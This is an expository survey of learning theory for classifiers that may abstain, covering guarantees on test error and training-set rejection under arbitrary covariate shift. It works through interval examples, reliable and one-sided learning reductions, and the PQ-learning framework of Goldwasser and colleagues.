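# Learning with abstention: classifiers that control both error and rejection under distribution shift

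## Training on one source of data and testing on another

A classifier is a program that gives each input a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". A learning algorithm builds one from labeled examples. The standard theory of learning assumes that the classifier will later face inputs from the same source as those examples, but the inputs often come from a different source. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because no training scan showed any. It also describes an online platform that has training data only from public messages, but whose classifier must also run on private messages that nobody is allowed to read and label.

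Learning with abstention is the branch of learning theory in which a classifier may decline to answer. When the source of data changes after training, researchers want to prove limits on both the classifier's errors on the new data and its refusals on data like the training data. The results of most interest hold however much the two sources differ.

### Terms and a running example

The learning algorithm, or learner, receives labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled examples from the test distribution Q, which is the source of later inputs. A fixed rule f, called the target, assigns each input a label of 0 or 1. The learner does not know f, but it has a concept class C, which is a set of candidate rules.

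The problem is realizable if f belongs to C and the same f labels both the training and the test data. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and test while the labelling rule stays the same. The theory therefore does not apply when the labelling rule changes, for instance if a legislature changes which images are illegal.

For example, suppose the inputs are numbers on a line, and C contains every rule that outputs 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it, plus the always-0 and always-1 rules. The training distribution P is uniform on [0,5] and the test distribution Q is uniform on [0,10], so half of all test points fall where there are no training points.

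- **Case A:** f is 1 only on [7,8]. Every training label is then 0. The always-0 rule fits the training data perfectly and errs on 10% of Q.
- **Case B:** f is 1 only on [2,3]. A reasonable sample has 1s in the middle and 0s on both sides, and any interval that fits it must end before 5. The training labels therefore settle the answer on all of (5,10], although P never goes there.

The shift from P to Q is the same in both cases, but a learner can infer more about the rest of the line from the training labels in one case than in the other. It has no labels from Q to check this against.

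### What learning theory guarantees when the source stays the same

When P and Q coincide, the theory is well established. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the standard definitions. A learner PAC-learns ("probably approximately correct") C if, for any accuracy ε and failure probability δ, some finite number of examples is enough for it to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with error at most ε. This must hold for every distribution and every target in C. Agnostic learning drops the assumption that some rule in C fits the labels, and requires the learner to come within ε of the error of the best rule in C.

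The simplest method for both tasks is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns a rule in C that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. An ERM oracle is a routine that does this for any labelled sample. In case A, many rules make no training mistakes, including the always-0 rule and the intervals [7,8] and [5.5,9], so the oracle could return any of them.

The number of examples needed for learning depends on the VC dimension d of the class C, which is the size of the largest set of points that rules in C can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because intervals can produce all four labellings of two points, but no interval labels three points 1, 0, 1 from left to right. Adding the two constant rules leaves d at 2. Up to constant factors, (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for PAC learning, while agnostic learning needs about (d + log(1/δ))/ε².

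All of this concerns error on P. In case A, the always-0 rule has zero error on P, which is the best PAC learning can achieve, but more training examples do not reduce its 10% error on Q.

### Why a learner that must always answer can fail

In general, a learner cannot do better by studying the unlabelled test points, as the interval example shows. The class C contains both the always-0 rule and the rule that is 1 exactly on (5,10]. Both rules label every training point 0, and the unlabelled test points are the same whichever rule is the target. The learner therefore receives the same input under both targets and has no basis for giving different outputs. Whatever it answers at a test point above 5 is wrong under exactly one of them. Its error rates on Q under the two targets therefore add up to at least 50%, so under one of them it errs on at least 25% of test points. If Q were uniform on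 (5,10], this lower bound would rise from 25% to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that covariate shift is not enough for domain adaptation (learning from one source in order to predict on another), even if we also assume either that P and Q look alike to the rules in C or that some single rule in C does well on both. For every learner and every pair of sample sizes, some labelling rule makes the learner err on at least half of the test distribution with probability at least one half. The proofs use the device above, two labelling rules that agree on the training data and disagree on the test data.

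A classifier trained on P can fail on Q even when P and Q are similar. In one of their examples, the training inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny number, all with label 0, and the test inputs are the even multiples, all with label 1. No input occurs in both sets, so a single labelling rule can fit both and covariate shift holds. Any interval of the line has almost the same probability under P as under Q, but the best threshold rule for the training data (1 below some cut-off and 0 above it) is wrong on nearly every test point. No rule in the class is good on both sources. In the interval example, by contrast, f is in C and makes no errors anywhere, but P and Q are far apart.

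Learning succeeds when both assumptions hold. A bound from 2006, which Ben-David and colleagues restate, limits the gap between a rule's error on P and its error on Q to the sum of two quantities. The first is the smallest combined error on the two sources that any single rule in C achieves. The second is a distance between P and Q, defined as twice the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to a region where two rules in C disagree. In the interval example, the combined error is 0 and the distance is 1, because (5,10] is such a region and has probability 0 under P and one half under Q. The bound then allows an error of 100% on Q, so it provides no information. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, also point out that computing distances of this kind can take exponential time,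 even for a class as simple as halfspaces, the rules that cut space in two with a flat boundary.

### Bounding the ratio between the two sources

Kalai and Kanade (2021) observe in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that much of the work on covariate shift assumes instead that the ratio Q(x)/P(x) is bounded. Suppose Q(x) ≤ M·P(x) for every x. Then the points a rule gets wrong have at most M times as much total probability under Q as under P, so a learner can achieve error ε on Q by achieving error ε/M on P. If the interval example trained on [0,10] and tested on [0,5], M would be 2 and the error would at most double. In the original example, the two intervals are reversed, and the ratio is one half on [0,5] and infinite above 5.

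*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2026) studies how to estimate the average of an unknown bounded function over the test distribution, such as the share of test points with label 1. The natural method is to weight each labelled training point by Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of its test density to its training density, which turns an average over P into an average over Q. This ratio has to be estimated, and a small error in a small P(x) can change it greatly. Adil and Błasiok show that one can still estimate the two densities separately, divide, and discard every training point whose estimated ratio is above a threshold B. They assume that the true ratio exceeds B/4 with probability at most ε over the test distribution, and the number of labelled examples needed grows as B²/ε².

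In the interval example that part is half of Q, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. They note that the task is impossible when P and Q do not overlap, even for someone who knows both densities exactly, so a better proof would not help.

Reweighting without such an assumption can also do harm. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks that have the same training data and that the learner cannot tell apart. In both, one threshold rule fits most of the training points, and another fits the few near the test region. Reweighting lowers the error from nearly 100% to nearly 0 in one task and raises it from nearly 0 to nearly 100% in the other.

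Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even with strong conditions linking the two sources and a small class that contains the target. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from Q, which are usually easy to obtain.

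### Allowing the classifier to abstain

The other way out is to change what the learner must deliver. A selective classifier h answers 0, answers 1, or abstains; "reject" and "abstain" mean the same thing. Research on such classifiers goes back decades, mostly for training and test data from a single source. Two quantities measure performance when the sources differ:

- The **error rate on Q** is the probability, for a random x from Q, that h answers and h(x) ≠ f(x).
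- The **rejection rate on P** is the probability, for a random x from P, that h abstains.

A classifier can avoid all errors by always abstaining, or avoid all abstentions by always answering 0. Keeping both the error rate and the rejection rate low for any P and Q is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues named this task PQ learning. Four classifiers for case A show how the two rates can differ.

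| Classifier in case A | Error rate on Q | Rejection rate on P | Rejection rate on Q | Wrong among answered test points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 0 everywhere | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Abstains everywhere | 0% | 100% | 100% | no answers |
| Answers 0 up to 5, abstains above | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Answers 0 up to 5 and on [7,8], abstains elsewhere | 10% | 0% | 40% | 16.7% |

The classifier should answer 0 up to 5 and abstain above that, and a learner can find this rule without labels from Q. When every training label is 0, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest abstaining on any stretch of the line that holds more than k test points and no training points, and answering 0 everywhere else. The true interval, if there is one, contains no training point, so it lies inside a single gap between neighbouring training points or beyond the last one. If the classifier answers on that gap, it makes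 at most k errors on the test sample. With 1,000 training points and 1,000 test points, the gaps inside [0,5] hold about half a test point each on average, while the stretch above 5 holds about 500. With k set to 10, the classifier therefore rejects the test points above 5 and very few others.

The learner needs the unlabelled test points to do this. The true interval could lie in a tiny gap between two training points, with Q concentrated on that gap, so a learner without test points would have to abstain on every gap to be safe.

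In case B the training data contain 1s, and only the interval's endpoints are uncertain. Suppose the outermost training points with label 1 are 2.01 and 2.98, and the nearest 0s are 1.97 and 3.04. Abstaining on the two gaps guarantees zero errors on Q. The gaps total 0.10 in length, so the classifier rejects 2% of P and 1% of Q.

The limit on rejections applies to P, even though the classifier is meant for Q, because no learner can guarantee few rejections on Q. Q may consist entirely of inputs whose labels the training data does not determine. However, the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. In the interval example, the event "x is above 5" gives the largest difference, and the distance is one half. To prove the bound, we can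 draw a point from P and then change it with probability equal to the distance, so that the result has distribution Q. If the classifier rejects the result, either it would have rejected the original point or the point changed. The third classifier in the table meets the bound exactly, since it rejects 0% of points from P and 50% from Q.

A finer bound holds where the sources overlap. On the points where Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x), the classifier rejects a share of Q that is at most Λ times its rejection rate on P. On [0,5], Q(x)/P(x) is one half, which matches the 2% and 1% in case B.

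The error rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all test points, including those on which the classifier abstains. A user who acts on an answer cares more about the share of given answers that are wrong, which can be much higher. For example, a classifier could answer on only 1% of points from Q, be wrong every time, and still have an error rate of 1%. A low rejection rate on P protects against this to the extent that P and Q overlap, and gives no protection if they are disjoint. If the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P are both at most 1%, and the total variation distance between P and Q is one half, the classifier answers on at least 49% of test points, so at most about 2% of its answers are wrong. The distinction also matters when reading the results of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the error rate in their theorems is a share of all test points, while the error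 rate in the curves from their experiments on handwritten letters is a share of answered points.

### The union bound

Proofs in this subject lean constantly on one elementary inequality. The union bound states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

Pr[A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₖ] ≤ Pr[A₁] + Pr[A₂] + … + Pr[Aₖ].

The events need not be independent. If they overlap, the sum counts the overlap more than once and the bound is too high, but it is never too low.

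The most direct use of the union bound is to limit the total probability of several small rejected regions. Suppose a classifier in the interval example abstains on [0,0.1], [4.8,4.9] and [4.85,4.95], perhaps because three separate tests each flagged one region. Each region has probability 2% under P, so the rejection rate on P is at most 6%. The true rate is 5% because the last two regions overlap. A proof can therefore limit the total rejection rate using only a limit for each region, even if the overlaps are unknown.

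The same inequality bounds the chance that any call to a subroutine fails by the sum of the chances that each call fails. An unlucky sample can mislead a learning algorithm, and a larger algorithm may call a learner many times. If it makes at most 50 calls and each fails with probability at most 0.1%, then all of them succeed with probability at least 95%. Kalai and Kanade divide the allowed failure probability equally over the largest possible number of calls. In their algorithm, the data for each call depend on the results of earlier ones, but the inequality still applies because it does not require independence.

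A fixed rule with error above ε has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting m random examples perfectly, which is at most e^(−εm). But the learner picks its rule after seeing the sample, so it may pick a bad rule that happened to fit. Adding the chances over all the rules in C bounds the probability that any bad rule fits. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive from this that a finite class of |C| rules needs at most about ln(|C|/δ)/ε examples to bring the error down to ε with confidence 1 − δ. If the endpoints of the intervals must be multiples of 0.1 between 0 and 10, C has 5,052 rules, and 1,314 examples from a single source bring the error down to 1% with 99% confidence.

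For an infinite class, a union bound over individual rules is useless because it sums infinitely many terms. But many rules give the same labels on a finite sample, so the bound can be taken over labellings instead. Intervals, for example, produce only 5,051 of the 2^100 possible labellings of 100 points. In general, the number of labellings grows no faster than the sample size raised to the power d, where d is the VC dimension. The argument extends to selective classifiers, where the learner chooses both the answers and the region of abstention after seeing the data. Goldwasser and colleagues build their selective classifiers from T + 1 rules in C and count at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) patterns of abstention on 2n points. The number of examples needed depends only on the logarithm of that count, so the extra examples needed to cover every possible output grow in proportion to d and T.

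## 1988 to 2014, abstaining when training and test data share a source

Even when the training and test data share a source, a classifier can have two reasons to abstain. The labels may be noisy, so that even someone who knew the source perfectly would be uncertain of the right answer, or there may be too little training data to determine it.

*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for rejecting inputs when labels are noisy and the designer knows the probability of each label at each input. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates the rule using a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and c for an abstention. The classifier should abstain when the probability of the less likely label exceeds c, because that is the probability that its best answer, the more likely label, is wrong. With c = 0.1, it answers at an input whose label is 1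 in 95% of cases and abstains at one whose label is 1 in 80% of cases. In a realizable problem every label is certain, so a classifier that knows the source never abstains, but a learner that has only seen a sample may still have reason to.

### A learner that never errs

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, study abstention due to insufficient evidence. They call a learner reliable if the classifier it returns never gives a wrong answer on any input. A learner whose classifier always abstains is reliable, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier says "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the same source as the training data.

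In a realizable problem a learner can be reliable, because the target f is always one of the rules in C that fit the training data. The learner keeps all of these rules. Where they all give the same answer, the classifier returns that answer, which must be f's, and it abstains everywhere else. In case B of the interval example, it abstains only on the two small gaps at the ends of the interval.

Rivest and Sloan used this idea to teach complicated rules in steps. They cite strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn every Boolean formula of reasonable size (yes-or-no attributes joined by "and", "or" and "not") from labelled examples alone. But a teacher can split the formula into short lines and teach them one at a time. Their example is a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a taxpayer's dependant, with seven attributes and seven lines. One line is "under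 19 or in college", a later line joins it with "is my child", and the last line gives the final answer. Each line joins only two attributes or earlier lines, so it has at most a few hundred possible forms, and the learner can list every form that fits the lesson's examples.

From the second lesson on, the learner has to compute the earlier lines itself and may get them wrong, because the teacher labels each example only with the correct value of the current line. The learner therefore uses an example only if, for every earlier line, all the remaining candidates agree on the line's value for that example. The true line is always among the candidates, so the value they agree on is correct. The finished program applies the same check to new inputs. For example, it can answer "I don't know" for an under-age great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. It can also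 report which line the candidates disagreed on, so that the teacher can repeat that lesson.

A union bound shows why the program seldom abstains. Suppose there are l lessons with at most K candidates each, and each lesson is long enough to remove every candidate that is wrong on more than a share ε/(lK) of inputs. The program abstains only where some surviving candidate is wrong, and at most lK candidates survive, so it abstains on at most a share ε of inputs. The method needs many examples because every surviving candidate must have error at most ε/(lK). A PAC learner needs only the one candidate it picks to be accurate, so its sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

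### What it costs never to err

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that no learner guaranteed never to err can abstain less than the one that answers only where all candidates agree. If a learner answers at an input x where two candidates disagree, its answer contradicts one of them, and that candidate could be the target. The source could also give x a small probability and divide the rest among the training points. The learner would then have some chance of seeing the same training data and being wrong at x.

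For a finite class, the abstentions do become rare as the sample grows, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove it with a union bound over sets of rules. Take any set of rules that all agree on at most a share 1 − ε of inputs. The whole set can survive m training examples only if every example falls where the rules agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|C| sets of rules, so the probability that any such set survives is at most 2^|C|·e^(−εm). It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate is at most

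(|C|·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

If there are fewer possible inputs than rules, the number of inputs can replace |C| in the bound. In the earlier example of intervals whose ends are multiples of 0.1, no rule changes its answer within any of the 100 cells between neighbouring multiples, so there are in effect 100 inputs. By this bound, 7,392 examples are enough to reduce the rejection rate to 1% with 99% confidence. For a PAC learner, 1,314 examples are enough to reduce the error to 1% with the same confidence.

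In general, the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with a class in which each rule assigns 1 to a different single input and 0 to all others. If the training labels are all 0, each example eliminates at most one rule, so the learner must see most of the inputs before it can answer on most of them.

Monotone conjunctions, which are rules such as "attributes 1, 4 and 7 are all present", behave in the same way. Suppose the source draws inputs that have exactly half of n attributes, and the target requires all n, so every label is 0. For any input x that the learner has not seen, the rule that requires exactly the attributes of x is 1 on x and 0 on every other input from the source. This rule and the target both fit the training data but disagree on x, so the learner has to abstain on every input it has not seen. There are 184,756 possible inputs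 with 20 attributes and about 10^29 with 100. Kivinen (1995), in *Learning Reliably and with One-Sided Error*, proved that no polynomial number of examples is enough to learn monotone conjunctions in Rivest and Sloan's sense.

Infinite classes can be even worse. In case A, suppose the test data also come from P, so there is no shift. Every training label is 0. For any point x outside the sample, some tiny interval contains x and no training point, so both this interval and the always-0 rule are still candidates. The learner must therefore abstain on every point outside the sample, however large the sample is. A PAC learner would return the always-0 rule and make no mistakes.

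This problem arises on the line because the learner has seen no 1s, but in the plane it can persist even after the learner has seen many. Let C contain the rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Let half of the inputs be the point (0,0), with label 1, and the other half be uniform on the segment from (0,1) to (1,0), with label 0. The rectangle with opposite corners at (0,0) and at an unseen point of the segment contains no other point of the segment. It fits the data, so the learner must abstain at that point, and its rejection rate stays at 50% however many examples it sees. Kivinen proved that no finite number of examples is enough for rectangles in two or more dimensions.

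Learning can require many examples even with simple sources, not just with sources chosen to make it hard, as in these examples. Kivinen (1990), in *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions*, found that rectangles can still require exponentially many examples when inputs are spread evenly. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, write that researchers mostly abandoned Rivest and Sloan's model by the early 1990s because of Kivinen's results. They also calculate how many examples halfspaces require when inputs are uniform on a ball in n dimensions. Apart from logarithms and factors that depend only on n, the number grows as (1/ε)^((n+1)/2), where ε is the rejection rate. For a rejection rate of 1% in nine dimensions, this expression is ten billion, while PAC learning to the same accuracy needs a few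 thousand examples, up to constants. The number of examples falls almost to the PAC level if the learner may also ask which of two inputs lies further towards the positive side.

El-Yaniv and Wiener revived the model as "perfect learning". They found that the outcome for halfspaces depends strongly on the shape of the data. In their worst case, the inputs lie on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, with label 1 on one arc and 0 on the other. A straight line can cut off the piece of arc between any two neighbouring training points without misclassifying either of them, so the training data don't determine the label of any unseen point and the learner rejects them all. If the data come instead from a mixture of finitely many Gaussians, the rejection rate with m training points shrinks as fast as 1/m, up to a power of log m whose exponent grows with the dimension. The classifier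 is also easy to run for halfspaces. It adds each new point to the training data once with label 1 and once with label 0, and abstains if a flat boundary can separate the 1s from the 0s in both cases.

All of this requires noise-free training labels. If some labels are wrong, there may be no rule in C that fits them all, leaving no candidates to compare. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extended the authors' earlier approach to noisy labels. Under certain conditions on the problem, their classifier matches the best rule in C wherever it answers, and the region where it abstains shrinks as the sample grows. But the method requires finding the rule with the fewest mistakes on noisy data, which can take very long to compute.

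### Limiting one kind of error at a time

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (2009; journal version 2012), accept a small error rate and allow arbitrary labels. They start from tasks in which one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, a spam filter does more harm by discarding a real message than by letting some spam through.

Let the source produce pairs (x, y), where the label y may be random even when x is known. The false positive rate of a classifier h, written FP(h), is the probability that h(x) = 1 and y = 0. The false negative rate FN(h) is the probability that h(x) = 0 and y = 1. Both are shares of all inputs, and they add up to the error rate. Kalai and colleagues define three kinds of learner, each of which must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ:

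- A positive reliable learner returns a classifier with a false positive rate of at most ε. Its false negative rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in C with no false positives.
- A negative reliable learner returns a classifier with a false negative rate of at most ε. Its false positive rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in C with no false negatives.
- A fully reliable learner returns a selective classifier with an error rate of at most ε. Its accuracy, the probability that it answers and is right, is at most ε below that of the best pair of rules.

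A pair consists of a rule c₊ in C with no false positives and a rule c₋ in C with no false negatives. It outputs the rules' shared label where they agree and abstains where they differ. A pair never errs, because c₊ is never wrong when it outputs 1 and c₋ is never wrong when it outputs 0. Kalai and Kanade keep the always-0 and always-1 rules in C so that there is always at least one pair to compare with, since the always-0 rule has no false positives and the always-1 rule has no false negatives.

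For example, let the inputs be uniform on [0,10]. Let the label be 1 on [2,3], a fair coin toss on (3,4.5], and 0 elsewhere. The coin-toss stretch holds 15% of inputs, and any answer there is wrong half the time, so every interval rule is wrong on at least 7.5% of inputs. The best rule with no false positives answers 1 only on [2,3] and misses the 7.5% of inputs that are in the stretch and have label 1. The best rule with no false negatives answers 1 only on [2,4.5] and is wrong on the 7.5% that are in the stretch and have label 0. The two rules disagree only on the stretch, so the pair abstains there and is right on the other 85% of inputs.

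Given enough examples, a learner could choose, from the rules with no false positives on the sample, the one with the fewest false negatives. But for many classes, nobody knows how to find that rule efficiently. Kalai and colleagues showed that an agnostic learner is enough to solve this problem.

### Turning an agnostic learner into a one-sided learner

An agnostic learner gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. To make it avoid false positives, Kalai and colleagues alter the labels before training. They leave every 0 as it is, keep each 1 with probability 1/2 + ε/4, and otherwise change it to 0. The inputs stay the same, so the method also works with an agnostic learner that succeeds only for one distribution of inputs, such as the uniform distribution.

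For each original label and each answer, the probability that the answer disagrees with the altered label is as follows.

| Original label | Classifier answers 1 | Classifier answers 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 − ε/4 | 1/2 + ε/4 |

On an input with original label 0, answering 1 instead of 0 adds a full mistake. On an input with original label 1, answering 0 instead of 1 adds only the difference between the two entries, which is ε/2. The error rate of any classifier g on the altered data is therefore

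FP(g) + (ε/2)·FN(g) + (1/2 − ε/4)·Pr[y = 1].

The last term is the same for every classifier, so a false positive now has weight 1 and a false negative has weight ε/2. If the learner kept 1s with probability exactly one half, false negatives would have weight 0 and the always-0 rule would be as good as any other. The extra ε/4 in that probability gives false negatives a small weight, which favors answering 1 where that is safe.

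With ε = 0.02, each label of 1 stays 1 with probability 50.5%. In the coin-toss example, 50.5% of the altered labels on [2,3] are 1, but only about 25% of those on (3,4.5] are. The best rule for the altered data therefore answers 1 exactly on [2,3], which is also the best rule with no false positives on the original data. More generally, answering 1 is optimal on the altered data only where at least 1/(1 + ε/2) of the original labels are 1, or about 99% for this ε.

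To turn this into a guarantee, let c be the best rule in C with no false positives, and run the agnostic learner on the altered data with accuracy ε²/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier h that it returns has an error rate there at most ε²/2 above that of c. After the common term cancels, this means

FP(h) + (ε/2)·FN(h) ≤ (ε/2)·FN(c) + ε²/2.

Both requirements for a positive reliable learner follow. Dropping FP(h) and dividing by ε/2 gives FN(h) ≤ FN(c) + ε. Because FN(c) is at most 1, dropping the FN(h) term instead gives FP(h) ≤ ε/2 + ε²/2, which is at most ε. The same argument with 0 and 1 exchanged gives a negative reliable learner.

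The reduction requires agnostic learning to accuracy ε²/2, which takes about 4(d + log(1/δ))/ε⁴ examples, up to constants. For ε = 0.02, that is 25 million times (d + log(1/δ)). The reduction calls the agnostic learner only once and adds only the work of altering labels, so one-sided learning is never much harder computationally than agnostic learning.

### Pairing two one-sided learners

Kalai and colleagues build a fully reliable learner from a positive reliable learner and a negative one. They run each with accuracy ε/4 and failure probability δ/2 to get classifiers h₊ and h₋. The combined classifier h outputs their shared label where they agree and abstains where they differ. By the union bound, both runs succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

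If h wrongly answers 1, then h₊ has made a false positive, which happens on at most ε/4 of inputs. If h wrongly answers 0, then h₋ has made a false negative, which also happens on at most ε/4. So h errs on at most ε/2 of all inputs.

For the accuracy, consider an input on which h does not give the right answer. Either h abstains, so h₊ and h₋ differ and one of them is wrong, or h errs and both are wrong. The probability of not giving the right answer is therefore at most the sum of the error rates of h₊ and h₋. Let c₊ and c₋ form the best pair. The error rate of h₊ is at most ε/4 from false positives plus FN(c₊) + ε/4 from false negatives. Likewise, the error rate of h₋ is at most FP(c₋) + ε/2. Hence

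1 − accuracy(h) ≤ FN(c₊) + FP(c₋) + ε.

The best pair never errs, so it fails to give the right answer only where it abstains. There, c₊ outputs 0 and c₋ outputs 1, so c₊ makes a false negative if the label is 1, and c₋ makes a false positive if it is 0. Neither rule makes a mistake anywhere else. So FN(c₊) + FP(c₋) is the probability that the best pair abstains, and the accuracy of h is at most ε below that of the best pair.

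In the coin-toss example, the best pair is right on 85% of inputs. With ε = 0.08, each one-sided learner has accuracy parameter 0.02. The classifier h₊ has at most 2% false positives and at most 7.5% + 2% = 9.5% false negatives. For h₋, these two bounds are swapped. The combined classifier errs on at most 4% of inputs. It errs or abstains on at most 11.5% + 11.5% = 23%, so it is right on at least 77%. At most 4 in 81 of its answers, or about 5%, are wrong.

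In this example, a rule that never abstains would be wrong on at least 7.5% of inputs. Setting ε = 0.08 lowers the error rate to at most 4%, in exchange for abstaining on at most 23% of inputs. A smaller ε lowers both bounds, towards no errors and 15% abstentions, but requires more data.

The pairing theorem applies to any pair of one-sided learners, whether or not they come from an agnostic learner. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, restate the theorem in this form and give faster one-sided learners for several classes.

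### Building a rule out of several parts

One pattern is often not enough to describe a category. A useful spam filter, for example, has to catch both messages that offer a bank transfer from abroad and messages that advertise a drug. If C contains the rules for single patterns, this filter is a disjunction of rules from C, which answers 1 if at least one of the rules does. Kalai and colleagues construct a positive reliable learner for disjunctions of s rules using only an agnostic learner for single rules.

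The disjunction learner of Kalai and colleagues starts from the always-0 rule. In each round it runs the one-sided learner on the inputs where its current rule still answers 0, and adds the result to the disjunction. To confine an agnostic learner to part of the inputs, they replace every label outside that part with a coin toss. Every rule is then wrong on half of the outside inputs, so only the inside inputs can make one rule better than another. When few inputs remain, the differences between rules are small and the agnostic learner must be more accurate. The disjunction learner therefore stops adding rules once it estimates that less than ε/2 of all inputs remain.

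Each round makes progress toward the best disjunction of s rules that has no false positives. None of its s rules has false positives either. On the inputs that remain in a given round, at least one of these rules covers 1/s or more of what the whole disjunction covers. The one-sided learner can miss only slightly more positives than this rule does, so it must answer 1 almost as often. Each round thus closes at least about 1/s of the remaining gap between how often the best disjunction answers 1 and how often the learner's own rule does. After M = s·ln(2/ε) rounds, the original gap has shrunk by a factor of (1 − 1/s)^M, which is at most ε/2.

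Over M rounds, the learner calls the one-sided learner with error tolerance ε/(2M) and failure probability δ/(2M) per call. The false positives therefore add up to at most ε/2, and the probability that any call fails is at most δ/2. In each round, the learner also estimates from a fresh sample how many inputs remain, and the other δ/2 bounds the probability that any of these estimates fails. For s = 10, ε = 0.08 and δ = 0.05, there are 33 rounds, each with an error tolerance of about 0.12% and a failure probability of about 0.08% for the call.

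The shortfalls from the individual rounds also add up to at most ε/2, so the learner's final rule answers 1 on at most ε fewer inputs than the best disjunction. Up to ε/2 of its 1s may be wrong, so it misses at most 1.5ε more positives than the best disjunction. Kalai and colleagues give this bound as ε, which the procedure achieves when run with a slightly smaller ε.

The construction also works for classes with no efficient agnostic learner then known, such as formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is a disjunction of conjunctions, such as "(Nigeria and bank and transfer) or (drug and discount)". In 2008 Gopalan, Kalai and Klivans had found an efficient agnostic learner for decision trees, which include single conjunctions. It works when inputs are uniform and the learner can request the label of any input. The disjunction learner turns it into an efficient positive reliable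 learner for DNF formulas under the same conditions. This was early evidence that avoiding one kind of mistake can be easier than minimizing all mistakes.

Kalai and colleagues also consider users who can tolerate some errors. The user sets limits on the rates of false positives and false negatives, and the learner tries to be right as often as possible within those limits. For inputs distributed uniformly on a ball, they solve this for classifiers that answer 1 in one halfspace, 0 in another, and abstain in between. The method fits two polynomials to the data by linear programming. Their degree grows as 1/ε², so the running time is polynomial in the number of dimensions for a fixed ε but grows exponentially in 1/ε.

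### Both kinds of learner in case A

The guarantees from this period can fail when the test data come from Q. In case A, where the target is 1 only on [7,8], they fail in two ways.

Rivest and Sloan's classifier is never wrong, so its error rate on Q is 0 however far Q is from P. But it abstains on everything outside the sample, so its rejection rate on P is 100%.

The pair of one-sided learners has the opposite problem. The always-0 rule has no false positives or false negatives on P, so both learners may return it. They then agree everywhere, so the pair never abstains and is wrong on all of [7,8]. The negative reliable learner could instead return the rule that is 1 on (5,10], which also makes no mistakes on P. If the other learner still returned the always-0 rule, the pair would abstain above 5. The negative reliable learner's guarantee holds for both rules because it covers only inputs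 from P.

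## 2020, the first guarantee for arbitrary test data

In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser presented a learner that, unlike these two classifiers, uses the unlabelled test points. They proved that it keeps both the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P low, for any P and Q and any class of finite VC dimension. Nobody had proved such a guarantee before, even for intervals on a line.

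### The definition of PQ learning

Goldwasser and colleagues give the learner n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled examples from Q. The learner PQ-learns C with accuracy ε and failure probability δ if, for every P, every Q and every target f in C,

Pr[(rejection rate on P) + (error rate on Q) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the two samples. The learner must run in polynomial time, and the number of examples it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. Kalai and Kanade instead require each rate to be at most ε, which changes ε by at most a factor of two. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate limit for each rate, so a user can accept more rejections in return for fewer errors.

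The definition limits rejections on P because no learner can guarantee few rejections on Q (see section 1). A user can still measure the rejection rate on either source without labels, by counting how often the classifier abstains. Measuring the error rate on Q would require labels from Q, so the user has to rely on the theorem for that rate.

### How much of the test data the classifier may reject

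Section 1 gave two bounds on rejections under Q. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. In the region where Q(x) ≤ Λ·P(x), the classifier rejects a share of Q that is at most Λ times its rejection rate on P.

To prove the second bound, we add up Q(x) over the rejected points in that region. Each term is at most Λ·P(x), and the sum of P(x) over all rejected points is the rejection rate on P. The total is therefore at most Λ times the rejection rate on P.

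The first bound can be much too high. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels pictures of mushrooms as edible or not. The training pictures show 100 species equally often. The test pictures show ten species equally often, nine from the training data and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, so the first bound allows a classifier that rejects nothing from P to reject up to 91% of pictures from Q. But such a classifier labels every picture of the nine familiar species, so it rejects at most 10% of the test pictures.

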